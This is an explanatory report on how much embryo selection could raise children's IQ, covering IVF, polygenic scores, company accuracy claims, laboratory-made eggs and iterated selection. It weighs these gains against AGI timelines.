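# How fast could embryo selection raise human intelligence, and would it matter before AGI?

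## What is embryo selection, and why compare its spread with AI timelines?

Embryo selection means using genetic tests to choose which embryo from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) to place in the womb. Clinics have done this since the early 1990s, mainly to avoid serious inherited disease. Newer tests estimate traits influenced by many genes, and a few companies now sell them as a way to pick the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence. If enough parents did so, the next generation would contain more people capable of difficult research. But those children would need decades to grow up and train, and artificial intelligence may do most research by then. So how much embryo selection could speed up research depends on how fast it spreads and how AI develops in the meantime.

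### An IVF cycle, step by step

A woman's ovaries normally release one egg a month. IVF works much better with many, so the patient first takes daily hormone injections that make many eggs ripen at once. This takes 8 to 14 days, according to *What is In Vitro Fertilization?*, a patient guide from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM). A second drug stops the ovaries from releasing the eggs too early, and the clinic tracks progress with ultrasound and blood tests. Clinics cancel up to 20% of cycles at this stage, often because too few follicles (the fluid-filled sacs that hold the eggs) have grown.

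If enough follicles have grown, the patient takes a final "trigger" injection. About 36 hours later, usually while the patient sleeps, a doctor uses ultrasound to guide a long needle through the vagina into each follicle and draws out the fluid and the egg. The average yield is 8 to 15 eggs, according to the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology (SART) in the United States. Laboratory staff then add sperm to the eggs in a dish or inject one sperm into each mature egg. A normal embryo has about eight cells by the third day. Between the fifth and seventh day it becomes a blastocyst, a ball of 80 or more cells with a small cluster inside. Many eggs never reach this stage, because some do not fertilise and some of the resulting embryos stop dividing.

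Genetic testing begins at the blastocyst stage. An embryologist removes a few cells from the outer layer, which will become the placenta, and leaves the inner cluster alone. *Pregnancies through oocyte donation*, a review of placental problems after egg donation, gives the usual number as 5 to 10. The clinic sends the cells to a genetics laboratory and stores the embryos in liquid nitrogen at −196°C, where they keep for years. Once the results are back, the parents and their doctor choose an embryo. In a later month, the clinic thaws it and places it in the uterus through a thin tube. A pregnancy test follows 8 to 14 days later. If the test is negative, the clinic can thaw another embryo without a new egg retrieval.

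This is a lot to ask of a couple who could conceive naturally. The hormones commonly cause bloating and nausea, and in under 1% of cycles they lead to blood clots and kidney failure. The needle occasionally injures the bowel or a blood vessel.

### Three kinds of test

Preimplantation genetic testing (PGT) is the general name for any genetic test of an IVF embryo. PGT-A counts chromosomes. An embryo with one missing or one extra often fails to implant or miscarries, and HFEA, the British fertility regulator, describes the typical user as a woman who has already had several miscarriages or failed IVF cycles. PGT-M looks for a single faulty gene that the parents know they might pass on, such as the one behind cystic fibrosis. As HFEA's *Pre-implantation genetic testing for monogenic disorders (PGT-M)* explains, couples who want this test must go through IVF even if they have no fertility problem.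 PGT-M is thus a precedent for fertile people using IVF purely in order to choose, though they do so to avoid a grave disease. (A related test, PGT-SR, serves parents who carry rearranged chromosomes.)

PGT-M can usually show whether an embryo has inherited the disease gene. Polygenic screening (PGT-P) instead ranks embryos by probability, using a very large number of DNA variants with tiny effects. Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues (2024) write in *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* that most of these variants are not causes themselves but sit near an unknown stretch of DNA that is.

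All of these tests can run on the same few cells. Capalbo and colleagues describe laboratories that read DNA from across each embryo's genome and combine it with the parents' DNA to reconstruct the embryo's sequence, from which they can compute any score. This is a small extra step for a couple already paying for PGT, but everyone else would also have to go through IVF.

Ranking embryos also helps only when there are several to choose from. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 310 IVF cycles at a hospital in Changsha, China, in which embryos were tested for single-gene disorders (PGT-M). These patients had unusually good prospects, yet only 55% of the cycles produced three or more embryos fit for transfer.

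The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) advises clinics not to offer polygenic screening outside supervised research, even for disease, and places selection for traits such as intelligence beyond the scope of reproductive medicine. Companies including Nucleus and Herasight nevertheless offer embryo testing for intelligence, according to Live Science (2026).

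### Polygenic scores

A polygenic score is a weighted sum. To build one, geneticists collect DNA from hundreds of thousands of people along with some measurement of each, such as a diagnosis or a test result. They then go through the genome one place at a time and check whether people with one version of the DNA there differ slightly, on average, from people with the other version. A typical study reads 500,000 to a million such places directly and infers millions more. Each place gets an estimated effect, *b*. A person carries zero, one or two copies of the version in question, a number we can write as *x*, and the score is

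score = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

Embryos from the same couple get different scores because each inherits a different random half of each parent's DNA. Selection can use only these differences, so a score that predicts differences between families may work less well for choosing among embryos. Parents who carry certain variants may also provide a certain kind of home. The variants then predict differences between families partly because of the home, and that part of the prediction doesn't help tell siblings apart. Capalbo and colleagues list further limits: the scores mostly leave out rare variants, sample size limits the accuracy of the effect estimates, and the scores are less accurate for people of non-European ancestry, whom most studies have neglected.

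Wang and colleagues give an example of "modest" accuracy within families. They applied a breast cancer score to 184 Han Chinese women, 74 with the disease and 110 of their unaffected sisters. A woman with cancer scored higher than a woman without it about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### What IQ measures

An IQ test scores a person's performance on reasoning, memory and vocabulary tasks relative to other people of the same age. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, one in 44 scores above 130, and roughly one in 740 scores above 145. IQ points show a person's rank rather than an amount of intelligence, so someone at 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone at 70. Because scores follow a bell curve, raising a whole population's scores by one point would increase the share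 of people above 145 by about a quarter, which matters a good deal for research.

The scores predict later achievement, even near the top. *SRG 4*, a 2014 instalment of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, cites work by Robertson and colleagues in which differences in test performance within the top 1% of quantitative ability were associated with differences in careers. It leaves open how much better someone with an IQ of 150 is at genetics research than someone with an IQ of 120, and how IQ relates to reflectiveness or to avoiding catastrophic mistakes. It also notes that average scores rose by about three points per decade for much of the twentieth century. Genes cannot have changed that fast, so test performance must also depend strongly on environment, though researchers still disagree about which environmental factors matter.

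The tests also leave out some valuable qualities. The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen campaigns for genetic enhancement, but his *FAQ* (2026) on whether AGI will come too soon for it to help lists wisdom, sanity, creativity, persistence and curiosity as distinct from intelligence and probably harder to raise. He hopes that if many people are born with high intelligence, some will have these other qualities by luck.

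### How the question arose

In October 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, announced a preprint by Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a former MIRI research fellow. The journal *Global Policy* published it the following February as *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement: Curiosity or Game-changer?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014). Shulman and Bostrom judged that selection alone could have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over the following fifty years, and that larger effects could build up if families repeated it over several generations. The fifty years run to 2064, so most of the period is still ahead.

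They expected much more from a second technology, eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. With those, a laboratory could in principle select embryos over several generations before any child was born, a procedure called iterated embryo selection. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, traces the idea in this form to Shulman in 2009.

MIRI's *New Paper*, the notice announcing the preprint, gives a strategic reason for an AI organisation to care about embryo selection. MIRI wanted someone to work out how to build "Friendly AI", meaning AI with goals that are good for people, before anyone built a powerful AI with arbitrary goals. Iterated embryo selection seemed to be one of perhaps two technologies that could raise human intelligence enough to change the odds of that happening. The other was whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain into software. MIRI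 did not know whether smarter people would improve the odds or worsen them. They might be wiser about AI, but MIRI thought they might also build it sooner, because work on raw capability is easier to divide among many researchers than work on making AI friendly.

*Superintelligence*, published later in 2014, listed biological enhancement as one of several paths to intellects far beyond the present human range, alongside AI, brain emulation, brain-computer interfaces and better-organised networks of people. Even there, biological enhancement was mostly a step towards machine superintelligence, which is where most of the paths probably end, according to *SRG 4*'s summary of the book.

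The subject has stayed with people from the same circle. Benson-Tilsen, too, once worked at MIRI, as Mother Jones (2026) reports. The objection he hears most is about time, and he concedes a large part of it: "If AGI comes within 15 years, reprogenetics is almost totally useless." (Reprogenetics is his word for choosing or changing the genes of future children.)

### AGI and timelines

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters define it differently, and stricter definitions lead to later predicted dates. Benson-Tilsen means a system that can improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after its creation, which is a much stricter definition than AI that can do most office jobs well.

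An AGI timeline spreads probability over many years because nobody knows when AGI will arrive. The simplest kind assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it has not arrived already, is always the same. Benson-Tilsen uses 5% a year as an illustration. At that rate, AGI is more likely than not to arrive within 14 years, but there is a 21% chance (0.95^30) that it will still not have arrived after 30. Children selected today therefore have about a one-in-five chance of mattering to research, which a reader would miss if the timeline were reduced to "about 14 years."

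### Five links

To get from a test on a few cells to a change in the world's research before AGI, one has to put a value on each of five things:

1. The gain per child, meaning the average predicted difference in IQ between the chosen embryo and a randomly chosen sibling embryo. It depends on how many embryos there are and how accurate the score is.
2. The number of children whose parents select in this way.
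3. The years until those children do research. Benson-Tilsen allows at least 15 or 20 for growing up, and scientific training takes longer.
4. The effect on research of each extra IQ point, given everything else that research needs.
5. The chance that AGI has not arrived by then.

The gain, the number of children, the effect per point and the chance of no AGI multiply together, so a very small value for any one of them keeps the result small even if the others are large. As a hypothetical example, if selection added 10 points per child and one child in a thousand had been selected, the average of that generation would rise by a hundredth of a point. A test twice as powerful would raise it by two hundredths, while getting one family in ten to use the original test would raise it by a full point. With numbers like these, improving the test adds very little until many more parents use it.

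The waiting time works differently because it affects the chance that AGI has not yet arrived. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it has not arrived after a 25-year wait is 28%. If uptake takes another 15 years to become large, that chance falls to 13% for the larger group of children born then.

The links also affect one another. A bigger gain per child would presumably attract more parents, and even AI well short of AGI could change how much an additional human researcher is worth.

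Embryo selection for intelligence has no single arrival date. The test is already on sale in the United States. Adoption, meaning a noticeable share of births, would come later. An effect on research would come later still, by at least the time it takes children to grow up and be educated.

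## How many IQ points can selecting an embryo add today?

If the best genetic scores now on sale are as accurate as their makers report, a couple of European ancestry with five usable embryos can raise their child's expected IQ by about 5.5 points by choosing the top-scoring embryo instead of a random one. Failed transfers cut that gain to about 3 points, because many couples end up with a lower-ranked embryo. Couples with fewer embryos or other ancestry gain less. These figures are predictions, since nobody has yet tested the IQ of a large group of selected children. The same short formula produces these figures and the larger ones in the companies' advertising.

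### The formula

IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If a polygenic score has a correlation of *r* with IQ, its predictions have a standard deviation of *r* × 15 points across the population. Geneticists usually report *r*², the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains. A score that explains 10% of the variance has an *r* of 0.316, so about two-thirds of people get a prediction within 4.7 points of the average.

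Embryos from one couple differ less than strangers do, because only about half of the genetic variation in a population is within families. Halving the variance divides the standard deviation by √2, which leaves *r* × 15/√2, or 3.35 points in this example.

The last ingredient is the number of embryos. Write *i*(*n*) for the average height of the largest of *n* random draws from a bell curve, measured in standard deviations above the mean. It is 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Then

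expected gain = *i*(*n*) × *r* × 15/√2

If the score explains 10% of the variance, the best of five embryos is 1.16 × 3.35 = 3.9 IQ points above the average of its siblings, and the best of ten is 5.2 points above. The table shows the gain for three levels of accuracy.

| Embryos | Score explains 5% | Score explains 10% | Score explains 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
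| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 |

Returns from extra embryos diminish quickly. In the middle column, the second embryo adds 1.9 points, the ten embryos after the tenth add 1.1 between them, and the next 80 add only 2.1. An extra embryo helps only if it scores higher than all the others. The eleventh has a one in 11 chance of doing so and the hundredth a one in 100 chance, and the improvement is usually very small. A hundred embryos is also far more than ovaries can supply, though laboratory-made eggs might one day change that. Better scores have diminishing returns too, because the gain is proportional to *r*, while the variance explained is *r*². Doubling the variance explained therefore multiplies the gain by only 1.41.

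### Estimates from 2014 to 2019

Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points. By the formula, a gain that large requires a genetic score that explains about half the variance in IQ. No such score existed then or exists now, so 11.5 points is best read as an estimate of what selection could do once the science of genetics is mature.

In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern Branwen (2016) pooled earlier studies and estimated that common DNA variants account for at least 33% of the variance in current intelligence test results. That would cap the gain from selecting among ten embryos at about 9 IQ points, however much data geneticists collected. The best genetic score available in 2016 gave about 3 points. Branwen then simulated the whole IVF process, including embryos with abnormal chromosomes, embryos that do not survive freezing,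 failed implantations and miscarriages. With data from two groups of IVF patients, the simulated gain was 0.39 points for one group and 0.68 for the other. The weakness of real scores therefore accounts for the drop from 11.5 points to 3, and losses during IVF account for the drop from 3 to less than 1.

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) was the first study to test the theory on real genomes. It used DNA and cognitive test results from 919 young Greek men. The researchers randomly paired the men into 500 "couples" on a computer and shuffled each pair's DNA, as reproduction would, to simulate 10 or 50 embryos. They then ranked the embryos with a genetic score that explained 4.3% of the variance in the men's own test results. The score ignores the sex chromosomes, so both members of a couple could be male. On average, the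 top-ranked embryo of ten had a predicted IQ about 3 points above that of its siblings, and the gain with five embryos would be about 2.5 points, both close to the theoretical values. The gain for a single couple ranged from about 1 to 7 points, because some couples' embryos differ more than others'.

Karavani and colleagues also looked at height, but not IQ, in 28 large families with an average of almost ten grown children each. Height scores were much more accurate than IQ scores, explaining about 24% of the variance, but the child with the top score was usually not the tallest. For IQ, they worked through a hypothetical case in which average parents pick from ten embryos using a score that explains 15% of the variance. Even if the score and the parents' IQs together captured every genetic influence on IQ, the child's IQ could easily fall anywhere between 88 and 125, with about a one in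 four chance of being below 100.

The same paper predicted that a score explaining four times as much variance would double the gain from ten embryos, to about 6 points. The companies say they now have scores of roughly that quality.

### What the companies now claim

Herasight entered the market in 2025 and said that selecting embryos with its genetic score for IQ could add 6 to 9 points, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. It also called the predictions of its competitor Nucleus misleading and unreliable.

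Herasight has since published a validation of its score. The main test used 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a British research database of about half a million volunteers. Herasight had removed these siblings from the data it used to train the score. Each volunteer had answered 13 verbal and numerical reasoning questions. The score's correlation with the results was 0.41 among unrelated people and 0.36 when Herasight compared only siblings with each other. The formula should use 0.36 as *r*, because parents are choosing among siblings. The correlation among siblings was also 0.36 in a smaller test on 736 pairs of American siblings aged nine and ten, who had taken ten cognitive tests.

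Herasight then adjusts these figures upwards because a test of thirteen questions measures ability poorly. When people take it twice, their two scores correlate at only about 0.61. This random error lowers the measured correlation between genes and ability, and the standard correction is to divide that correlation by the square root of the test's reliability. The correction raises the British sibling figure to 0.46, or 0.45 when combined with the American data. It makes sense because selection changes a child's ability, not their luck on the day of a test. A separate method, which estimates underlying ability from several tests, gave 0.44 in both groups.

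With an *r* of 0.45, selecting the best of five embryos adds 5.5 points, and selecting the best of ten adds 7.3. Without the correction, the British figures would be 4.4 and 5.8. The advertised gain of 6 to 9 points is therefore arithmetically possible, but 6 points takes about six embryos and 9 points takes about 21, and few couples will ever have 21.

Outsiders cannot fully check the score because Herasight kept the details of its construction secret for commercial reasons. One of the three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless the company disclosed them. The editor accepted it anyway, but acknowledged that nobody could independently verify how much variance the score explains. Herasight also ran the same tests on a weaker score that anyone can rebuild from public data, which supports its methods more than its headline number.

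Nucleus advertises a bigger figure. The model it presented in September 2026 uses about 7 million genetic variants and predicts an average difference of 14.3 points for ten embryos. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains that this is the difference between the highest-scoring embryo and the lowest. Parents without scores would get a random embryo, so the expected gain is the difference between the highest score and the average. That is half the advertised figure, because scores follow a bell curve and the lowest of ten is, on average, as far below the mean as the highest is above it. Nucleus's own methodology puts the gain at about 7.2 points.

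The formula reproduces these figures. A gap of 14.3 points between the best and worst of ten embryos implies an *r* of 0.44, or 19% of the variance. Nucleus reports the same accuracy from an evaluation on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in UK Biobank. For five embryos it reports a gap of 10.8 points, which implies a gain of 5.4. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ…*, mentions an outside analysis that put the real advantage closer to 5 points. The two rivals report almost the same accuracy, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both relied on the same British volunteers.

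The National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's own watchdog, reviewed Nucleus's marketing in September 2026 and found that the company had overstated its accuracy for IQ, height, eye colour and disease risk (The Biotech Times, *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims*, 2026). It said Nucleus had not shown that it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal.

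That objection is right, but it does not contradict an average gain of several points. If a score explains 19% of the variance in IQ and siblings' IQs have a correlation of about 0.5, the higher-scoring of two embryos from the same couple will grow up to have the higher IQ about 64% of the time. Parents who expect the test to find the cleverest child will often be wrong, but if thousands of them used it, their children's average IQ would still rise.

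### Accuracy between siblings

The geneticist Sasha Gusev argues that better data will not make selection for IQ much more effective. In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, Gusev uses genetic data on siblings to estimate that any score made from common variants could explain at most 14% of the variance in IQ within families. Selecting from ten embryos with such a score would add at most about 6 points. The best published score at the time explained 4.9%.

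Herasight's uncorrected sibling result is 12.6% of the variance, just under this ceiling, while its corrected result of 20% and Nucleus's 19% are both above it. They may exceed the ceiling because it was also estimated from imperfect tests but not corrected for them. If those tests were about as unreliable as UK Biobank's, the corrected ceiling would be about 23%, or nearly 8 points from ten embryos. In that case, the companies and their critic roughly agree about the size of the effect, and today's scores already provide most of the gain possible from common variants. Further gains would have to come from rare variants or more embryos.

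Gusev also notes that when one person takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, the two results differ by 8 points on average. A family would struggle to notice a gain of 5 or 6 points, which is a good reason for parents to hesitate before paying. Random test error matters much less for the effect on a whole generation, because it averages out over thousands of children.

Many polygenic scores predict differences between siblings far less well than differences between strangers. According to King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict*, scores can explain up to 18% of the differences between people in cognitive and educational outcomes. But the intelligence-testing site RiotIQ reports that the scores lost about half their predictive power when the King's researchers compared siblings. Differences in families' social and economic status accounted for most of this drop. Halving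 a score's correlation with IQ halves the gain from selection, while halving the variance it explains cuts the gain by 29%.

Scores for educational attainment lose especially much of their accuracy among siblings. Emily Merchant of UC Davis says that the latest one explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but about 5% among siblings. Herasight left years of schooling out of its training data for this reason, which may be why its score's correlation was only 12% lower among siblings in the British data. The gains of 5.5 and 7.3 points already use sibling figures, so they need no further discount for this loss.

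Genetic variants can affect a child's test results directly or through the home that the parents provide. Gusev cites an analysis of IQ in UK Biobank by Young and colleagues in which the correlation between these two effects was −0.59, so variants that raised results when the child carried them tended to go with lower results when the parents did. One would expect the two effects to run in the same direction. Young and colleagues suggested that the database's unrepresentative volunteers might have distorted the figure, but their simulation of such a distortion produced a correlation of only −0.26. Gusev doubts that genes really work in opposite directions in parents and children, and takes the result as a sign that something unknown is affecting the data. Comparing siblings avoids most of the problem, since they have the same parents, but it could still matter when the selected children become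 parents.

### Other ancestries

Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* warns that there is little guarantee the predictions hold for people without European ancestry, and that even for Europeans, polygenic scores predict too little to be part of standard medical care anywhere. The second point matters less for embryo selection, because a doctor needs an accurate prediction for one patient, while selection can work with any score that ranks siblings better than chance.

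Ancestry does limit the gain. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* says that companies' scores differ greatly in how well they work across ancestry groups. When the company tested its IQ score on American children, the effect was 89% as large in Hispanic children as in children of European ancestry, 66% in African Americans and 59% in East Asians. If the loss is the same between siblings as between the unrelated children Herasight compared, the gain from selecting among five embryos would shrink in proportion, to about 3.7 points for an African American couple and 3.3 for an East Asian one. The East Asian figure comes from only 136 children, and its margin of error is so wide that the true loss could be anywhere from almost none of the effect to almost all of it.

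### From a ranked list to a baby

A typical IVF cycle yields three to eight viable embryos, with a median of five, according to Karavani and colleagues. Gusev calls ten healthy embryos "already quite optimistic". In the hospital records from Changsha, little more than half of the cycles produced at least three, which supports his view. At Herasight's prediction accuracy, selecting from three embryos adds 4.0 IQ points, and selecting from two adds 2.7.

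The formula also assumes that the top embryo becomes a baby. Suppose instead that each transfer has a 50% chance of leading to a birth, whatever the embryo's score, and that couples transfer their embryos one at a time, from highest score to lowest, until one succeeds. Half of the couples then have a baby from the top embryo, a quarter from the second and an eighth from the third, which in a batch of five is average. Among couples who have a baby, the gain from five embryos falls from 5.5 points to 3.1. With three embryos it falls from 4.0 to 1.7, and with ten from 7.3 to 5.3. If each transfer had a 60% chance instead, the gain from five embryos would be 3.7 points.

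Some patients would gain even less. Scaling Branwen's results for the two groups of real IVF patients up to Herasight's accuracy gives gains of roughly 1 point and 1.7 points. Infertile and older patients produce fewer good embryos, so young, fertile couples who used IVF only to select an embryo should gain more. They could also repeat the egg retrieval, which would require another round of injections. Under the even-chance assumption, going from five embryos to ten adds 2.2 points.

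About 3 points is therefore a more realistic estimate than 7 for the average child born after selection, and even that assumes five embryos, European ancestry and parents who select only for IQ.

### Trade-offs with other traits

Most parents don't care only about IQ. The diyhpl.us interview with Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, discusses why most don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence. If parents give equal weight to IQ and to an unrelated health score, the expected IQ gain from five embryos falls by a factor of √2, from 5.5 points to 3.9, before accounting for failed transfers. Expected health improves in return, and Branwen argues that selecting on many traits at once is worth several times as much overall as selecting on one.

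More worryingly, the variants that raise IQ might also do harm. Some variants associated with higher cognitive ability are also associated with autism and anorexia. Herasight checked 20 measures of psychology and behaviour in American children of European ancestry. Children with higher IQ scores had fewer ADHD symptoms and fewer psychotic-like experiences, and no more autistic symptoms than other children. But the children were unrelated, so better-off homes may explain part of the pattern. The company also checked 19 diseases among British siblings. Most estimates pointed towards lower risk, but only the one for high blood pressure was statistically clear. Large harms from common conditions therefore look unlikely, but the data are too limited to rule out small harms or an increase in a rare condition.

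### Siblings in place of selected children

According to Branwen, the first baby from polygenic screening was born in 2020, and companies have sold screening for IQ at any significant scale only since about 2025. All the evidence on accuracy therefore comes from ordinary siblings. This is good evidence because chance determines which half of a parent's DNA each child receives, so comparing siblings with different scores is close to running a randomised experiment. Embryos from the same parents differ in score for the same reason.

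The substitution still has weaknesses. The British volunteers were born between the 1930s and about 1970, and the variants that helped them do well on tests may matter more or less for children born now. The similar result in American nine- and ten-year-olds is reassuring, but it rests on only 736 pairs. Laboratories also have to read an embryo's DNA from a few cells, which is harder than reading an adult's from blood or saliva, and any errors would reduce the gain.

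A direct test would compare children born from selected embryos with children born from randomly chosen IVF embryos. Researchers would need about 390 children in each group to reliably detect a difference of 3 IQ points. In the mid-2030s, children selected as embryos in 2025 and 2026 will reach the age of the American test group.

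## Could laboratory-made eggs change the forecast?

Laboratory-made eggs could change the forecast a lot, but probably not before about 2040. They could let a couple choose from a hundred embryos instead of five, which would raise the realistic gain from about 3 IQ points to nearly 11. The woman would also not need hormone injections or egg retrieval. But as of late 2026, nobody has reported growing a human egg from stem cells to the point where sperm can fertilise it.

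### From a blood sample to an egg

In vitro gametogenesis (IVG) means making eggs or sperm in the laboratory. Scientists usually start with a few blood or skin cells and reprogram them into induced pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. Asimov Press' *Making Eggs Without Ovaries* calls this first step routine for human cells. Turning the stem cells into eggs or sperm is much harder.

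The stem cells must first become primordial germ cells, the embryonic precursors of eggs and sperm. These cells remove most of the chemical marks on their DNA that control which genes are active. They then multiply into cells called oogonia and begin meiosis, the division that shuffles a person's two sets of chromosomes and leaves the egg with one. In a girl, meiosis starts before birth. Each young egg then pauses for years inside a follicle, surrounded by a layer of support cells. For the egg to mature, the follicle must grow, and the egg must enlarge, acquire new chemical marks and resume meiosis.

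Germ cells need signals from the ovary to do all this, so a laboratory has to grow ovarian tissue as well. In the National Academies' *State of the Science* (2023), Katsuhiko Hayashi of Osaka University, whose team did much of the pioneering work in mice, lists making both germ cells and ovarian cells among the essential steps.

### A hundred embryos instead of five

*Polygenic Selection of Embryos*, an essay by galaga on the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that the number of eggs a clinic can collect limits selection today. Making eggs in the laboratory (IVG) might remove that limit. In its announcement *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026), Conception, a Californian company whose process starts with blood, describes thousands of "mini-ovaries" containing millions of future egg cells. Even if very few of those cells matured, a couple could have a hundred embryos.

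At the accuracy Herasight reports for its score, the best of 100 embryos has a predicted IQ 12 points above the average of its siblings. A thousand embryos would raise this to only 15.5 points. Failed transfers matter less with a large batch. If half of all transfers succeed, the gain falls from 5.5 points to 3.1 with five embryos, but only from 12 to 10.7 with a hundred, because the second and third best of a hundred are nearly as good as the best. These figures assume that embryos from laboratory-made eggs are as healthy as ordinary ones, but so far they are not, even in mice.

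Some people would also object to creating large numbers of embryos to test and discard. Landecker and Clark (2026) report in *Considerations for the future of in vitro gametogenesis in fertility care* that many participants in their focus groups disliked the idea.

The second benefit of IVG may matter more for how many people use selection. A fertile couple who want to choose an embryo now need hormone injections and egg retrieval, which IVG would replace with a blood sample. At the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Potential Clinical Implications of IVG* (2023), Hugh Taylor, a fertility doctor at Yale, suggested that safe and affordable IVG could largely replace retrieval for IVF patients in general. The lawyer Katherine Kraschel speculated there that IVF might also become cheaper, because stimulating the ovaries and collecting eggs is the most expensive part. She may eventually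 be right, but the first treatments would probably be expensive because labs would have to grow ovarian tissue for months for each patient.

A more modest use of stem cells has already led to a birth in a trial by the company Gameto, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. Gameto matures eggs in a dish beside ovarian support cells grown from stem cells. The eggs still come from the woman's ovaries, so they must be collected with a needle, and the method doesn't supply hundreds of embryos.

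### What works in mice

Scientists have made mouse eggs entirely in the laboratory for ten years. *Artificial Gametogenesis and In Vitro Spermatogenesis*, a 2025 review, dates the main steps. In 2011 researchers made mouse germ cell precursors from stem cells and transplanted them into testes, where they became sperm that produced offspring. In 2016 Hayashi's team turned mouse stem cells into eggs entirely in culture. According to Conception, which now works with Hayashi, pups from these eggs lived normal lifespans and had healthy pups of their own. In 2023 his team made eggs from male mouse cells, and Scientific American's *Mice with Two Fathers?* describes the offspring.

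Laboratory-made eggs still rarely produce healthy mice. The process takes about two months, and Landecker and Clark note that researchers had to transfer hundreds of embryos to get a very small number of live pups. They attribute the losses to incomplete resetting of the chemical marks, errors in meiosis and failed fertilisation. Such losses are acceptable in mouse research but not in a fertility clinic, where patients would face repeated miscarriages.

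### How far human cells have come

In 2018 researchers turned human stem cells into cells resembling oogonia. This took about four months and relied on support cells from mouse embryos. The oogonia-like cells did not go through meiosis.

Pierson Smela, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Initiation of meiosis from human iPSCs under defined conditions*, tried to start meiosis in human stem cells without first turning them into primordial germ cells. They switched on selected genes and treated the cells with a drug that strips chemical marks from DNA. Within 15 days, 16% to 22% of the cells had gene activity typical of meiosis. Under the microscope, chromosomes had begun to pair, but the pairing was defective and the cells could not continue. The drug also left some marks in place and removed others that a working egg would have to regain.

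In June 2026, Conception announced that it had grown primary oocytes, which are immature eggs that have begun meiosis, inside follicles made entirely from human stem cells. The company believes this is a world first. The biggest remaining step is to grow the follicles to the size at which IVF doctors collect eggs. In a statement reprinted in *Conception Grows First Early Human Eggs From Stem Cells* (Langtree, 2026), the company says this "should be quite doable" because it has already done it with donated human tissue.

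The donated-tissue result is encouraging, but the eggs in that tissue had gone through their early development in a human body. Follicles made from stem cells may carry faults that only appear later. Conception shows that the proteins that pair chromosomes assemble correctly. This is necessary for a healthy egg, but it doesn't prove that the chromosomes will later separate correctly. Outsiders also have little evidence beyond Conception's own account. Landecker and Clark had warned a few months earlier that commercial investment was making the field less transparent.

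A team at Oregon Health & Science University instead removes the chromosomes from a donor's egg, puts in the nucleus of a skin cell, and makes the egg expel roughly half of the new chromosomes. The process takes less than a day. About 8% of the fertilised eggs became blastocysts, and every embryo had the wrong number of chromosomes. Even a perfected version would do little for embryo selection, because it uses up one donated egg for each new one. Hayashi makes the same point about donor eggs in Saey's *Scientists made human egg cells from skin cells*.

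### Iterated embryo selection

Ordinary selection ends when the chosen embryo goes into the womb. In iterated embryo selection, that embryo would instead become a parent of the next batch:

1. Fertilise many eggs, test the embryos and choose the one with the highest score.
2. Grow stem cells from it.
3. Turn those stem cells into eggs or sperm.
4. Combine them with eggs or sperm from another chosen embryo, which gives a new batch.
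5. Repeat as often as desired, then place the best embryo from the last batch in the womb.

Animal breeders had a similar idea first. Gwern Branwen's bibliography, the *‘gametogenesis’ directory*, lists a 1991 paper on "velogenetics", which combined genetic markers with manipulation of germ cells, and a 2018 paper on breeding livestock in the laboratory.

The gains add up because the average score of a batch of embryos equals the average score of its two parents. If both parents are embryos with a 12-point advantage, their offspring will average 12 points higher too. Meiosis reshuffles the parents' DNA, so the new embryos still differ from one another about as much as any siblings do, and choosing the best of 100 adds roughly another 12 points. The table assumes that every batch has 100 embryos, that predictions are as accurate as Herasight's, and that the people who supply the DNA are unrelated.

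| Rounds | People supplying DNA | Average share from each | Gain on paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 12 points |
| 2 | 4 | 25% | 24 points |
| 3 | 8 | 12.5% | 36 points |
| 4 | 16 | 6% | 48 points |

Few parents may want this, partly because after three rounds each of them would be about as closely related to their child as a great-grandparent is (third column). They could avoid this by crossing their own embryos, but the child would then be as inbred as the child of a brother and sister, with a much higher risk of recessive disease. Inbreeding would also make the embryos in later rounds more alike, leaving less variation to select from.

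The predicted gains also become less believable with each round. About one person in 26 scores as high as the best of 100 ordinary embryos, so geneticists can check how such people turn out. After three rounds, the score would be 5.3 standard deviations above average. Only about one person in 20 million scores that high, so a database of half a million volunteers probably contains nobody who does. Adding up small genetic effects might still work at that extreme, but no one could check before the children grew up.

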